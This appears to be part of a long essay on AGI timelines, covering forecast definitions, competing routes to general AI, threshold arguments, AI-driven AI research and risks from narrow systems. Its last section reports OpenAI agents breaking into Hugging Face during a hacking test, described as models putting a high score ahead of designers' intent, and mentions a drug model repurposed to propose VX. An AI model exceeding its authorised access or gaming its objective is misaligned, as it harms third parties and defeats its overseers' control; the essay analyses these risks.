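Some pairs of rows show roughly how much the definitions matter. The two Metaculus questions have about the same number of forecasters, and the date for the harder definition is a little over three years later. FRI's definition is much like that of the top-expert-dominating AI, which is if anything more demanding, yet their dates are about 20 years apart. FRI did its survey in April and May, before the evidence that led AI Futures to change its forecasts. But Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that this evidence moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher by only about three years, from 2030 to 2027. If FRI's experts had moved as far, most of the gap would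 remain. So definitions seem to explain a few years of the spread, and beliefs about the pace of progress seem to explain most of the rest.

Forecasters also have to guess how much skill a milestone requires. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder must complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but in April he cut the requirement to one-year tasks. He assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, so that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that any finite length of task corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

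Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason not to treat 2050 as the cautious default. It is weaker evidence about when AI will master the last, rarest tasks in every office job, because the 18 months of progress were mostly on measurable tasks.

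A forecast without a definition is even harder to score. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

### Three routes

Forecasters who agree on a milestone can still disagree about how AI will reach it. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, expects AI to improve as most technology does, by accumulating many separate tools. On this view, no single insight supplies general intelligence, so no project suddenly leaves the others behind. In 2012 Hanson said he had asked a few AI researchers how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability over the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. If progress continued at that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away.

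The main objection to Hanson's view is that one method can supply many tools at once. Large language models learned to translate, summarise and write programs from the same training on text, whereas Hanson's calculation assumed that each speciality would keep advancing at its old pace. Other parts of his view have held up better. Developers now buy practice environments for one skill after another, and several companies have models of similar ability.

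Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes what he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Some services develop new ones. In the invented office, for example, the first customs declaration would go to a service that builds a customs service. The collection keeps growing in this way until it covers nearly everything people want. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, and nobody has to build a single agent with long-term goals.

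The complaint that a fixed list can't cope with new tasks doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, because his list isn't fixed. Critics object that one broad agent may still work better. An agent that has read a firm's email, for example, doesn't need a separate service to identify which customer an invoice is for. Buyers may prefer such an agent even if separate services are safer.

Events have partly supported each side. People mostly use AI in bounded sessions that start afresh, and models call specialised tools. But the part that reads the request and plans the work is usually a frontier model, which is among the broadest AI systems. Companies are also giving models longer tasks and more freedom to act. Current products look rather like Drexler's services to customers, but developers build many of them from one general system.

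Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes between training a system on the task it will perform and training it on other tasks from which it can generalise. He thinks training on the task itself could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but not for a job such as running a large company. If a chief executive's big decisions took five years to show results, a system that needed 1,000 practice decisions, one after another, would need 5,000 years. It would have to learn most of its skill from other tasks, as human executives do.

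One reply is that developers can divide the job into parts and train a model on each in a simulator. Budgets, contracts and sales calls all leave records, and a simulated company can fail and restart within minutes, so the model can practise many times. But a simulator prepares a model only for the kinds of problems its builders included, a limit Waymo met with its cars. The two ways of learning are also less separate than they looked in 2020. In *SWE-RL*, training on software problems improved a model's mathematics, so practice on listed tasks can produce some generalisation. How much it will produce for a job like running a company is still unknown. Mollick's trial business, which was much simpler, ended before it had a customer.

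Forecasters would watch different things depending on which route they expect. Someone who agrees with Hanson would count the skills AI still lacks. One who agrees with Drexler would watch how quickly and cheaply developers can add a missing service, and one who agrees with Ngo would watch how well models do jobs they weren't trained for.

### A threshold or a slope?

Counting the skills AI systems have is a poor way to forecast AI progress if generality arrives all at once. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that it does. He thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computing device either is or isn't Turing-complete.

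Ruthenis's example of a system without it is a language model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and then works out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. The word is new, but the model already has a slot for the name of a variable, like the slot that held the name Pradeep in McDermott's table. Ruthenis suspects that language models do everything this way, with slots at higher and higher levels, up to "do mathematics" or "do philosophy". They would then be able to adapt in a huge number of ways but unable to create new ones. A general intelligence can form a concept that it has no slot for and immediately use that concept to plan.

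Ruthenis thinks people are past the threshold because we have never met anything we couldn't in principle understand. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, we probably wouldn't notice what we couldn't grasp.

The replies to his post contain two main objections. The commenter cfoster0 sees "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock", and argues that if cognition resembles computing, the threshold for such a property is very low. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells with one simple rule for changing colour, is already Turing-complete. Everything useful comes afterwards, from more memory and better programs. Besides, people once thought that chess, language and art required a general core, but engineers were able to break each one down into parts.

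Another commenter accepts that universality may be all or nothing but expects no jump when a system reaches it. The underlying abilities, such as learning complex and widely applicable rules, would improve steadily until they passed the required level.

The two sides disagree most about warning signs. Ruthenis argues that the general part of a new system would at first be small and rarely control its behaviour, so the system would act almost exactly like a very good system without that part. By the time the difference showed in its behaviour, the system would probably be well above human level. To detect the change earlier, developers would have to examine the model's internals with tools they don't yet have. If generality instead develops gradually, performance on unfamiliar tasks should also improve gradually, and developers who expand a system slowly could stop in time.

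Ruthenis considers a test in which a model learns everything known up to some date and then has to make the discoveries that came next. If those discoveries came soon after that date, the model might succeed by joining two known ideas. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, and only a dangerous genius would pass. He concedes that a gap of intermediate length might work but doubts that anyone could find it.

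Scores on ARC-AGI-3 look more like a slope. The best score rose in several steps from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, and everyone could see the intermediate models. Ruthenis could answer that these models only had more slots. No score could prove him wrong, which is a weakness in his position. Still, a slope that steep is little comfort to anyone who needs years to prepare. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views are close to Ruthenis's, now put the case more modestly. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from If Anyone Builds It, their best guess is that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but they call this "just a guess".

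A third commenter suggests a way in which both sides could be partly right. Suppose each improvement to AI leads to r further improvements, each of those leads to r more, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r):

| r | Total improvement from one initial step |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Even if r rises smoothly, the result changes from modest to explosive over a small range around r = 1. Nothing special happens inside the system at that point, so the threshold doesn't depend on a core of general intelligence.

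### Would skill in AI research be enough?

If AI systems could do AI research, other gaps in their abilities might not matter for long, because the systems could build whatever was missing. This is why AI Futures gives so much weight to the superhuman AI researcher. A commenter on a 2014 essay by Stuart Armstrong had already asked what to call an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences.

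The argument appeals to people who think narrow skills are enough, since it requires only one more, skill at AI research. Patel, who doubts that trained skills add up to a worker, finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that has defeated researchers for decades. But a process can produce an ability it lacks. Evolution produced people who can learn a new task from a page of instructions, though it can't do so itself. It also took a very long time, so the example shows only that Patel's objection isn't decisive, and how well AI does research still has to be measured.

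Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the company's figures to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, however, and leading a task isn't the same as doing it without people. Even if the 26% took no time at all, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. (Claude also helps with the rest, so the real gain could be larger.)

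METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development. In November they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by then. Their simplest calculation assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

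Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in its report, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts the report with richer data from OpenAI, which show only a small increase on a similar measure. OpenAI's staff still valued the help, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters trust benchmarks too much, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. On the companies' own tasks, models succeed 80% of the time at work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave times 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for some tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Researchers may give AI the jobs they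 are least sure it can do, so these figures don't show how it would do on a random sample of their work. They are still a better guide to how well AI can do AI research than tests made of tidy, self-contained problems. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

A small experiment suggests that AI agents still lack *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile questions and promising experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, and newer models may do better,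 but the result fits the AI Futures Project's own view that research taste is now the main limit.

Research taste is hard to train with the usual practice environments because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good, whereas code can be checked with tests. This is a milder form of the problem Ngo raises about chief executives, because an AI company can run thousands of small experiments and learn which ideas worked, while a firm has only one history to learn from. Whether those experiments are enough to train research taste may determine whether r ends up above or below 1 for AI companies.

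According to The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, that level meant help equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Even with that much help, the researcher would still decide what the assistant should work on.

Even a superhuman AI researcher would not immediately have every other skill. It might invent a way to learn from 50 slides instead of 50,000, but it could not know how the biologist's laboratory stains its slides without seeing some. The argument therefore gives more support to a forecast of rapid progress in what AI systems can learn than to a forecast that they will immediately take over all work, and the two should be forecast separately.

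### Danger without generality

A system doesn't have to do every job, or even one whole job, to cause a disaster. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, illustrates this with three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. He supposes that a system's power is the product of its scores and that these three systems are equally hard to build:

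| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

In Armstrong's example, the most lopsided system is the most powerful. He concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow skill. It would still need that minimum, because a zero in any factor makes the product zero. Armstrong chose the numbers to show that this is possible, and he still thought that general systems deserved the most worry. One reason, according to a commenter, is that a general system can search for the easiest way to gain power, while a narrow system has only one way, which has to work.

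Another commenter notes that a person can supply the skills that a narrow program lacks. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program could do nothing else, and somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, but its narrowness would not have mattered to a chemist with bad intentions.

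Broader systems can also do harm long before they match people at everything. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of models putting a high score ahead of what their designers wanted. Frontier models can do a great many things, so these agents were not narrow in Armstrong's sense, but they didn't need an employee's ability to learn a job over six months to carry out the attack.

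The share of tasks a model can do can be a misleading guide to how dangerous it is. A model that fails at 40% of office tasks may be more dangerous than one that fails at 5%, if the first can break into a power company's network and the second can't. Uneven skills make this more likely, because the dangerous skill may be one of the model's strongest.

Zvi separates several dates that people often treat as one, including when AI gains a particular ability, when it takes over AI research and when people can no longer change the outcome. The last date could come before there is a system that everyone agrees to call general. Someone planning for a cyberattack should therefore ask when AI will be able to carry one out and whether defenders will be ready, even if FRI's experts are right that AGI is decades away.
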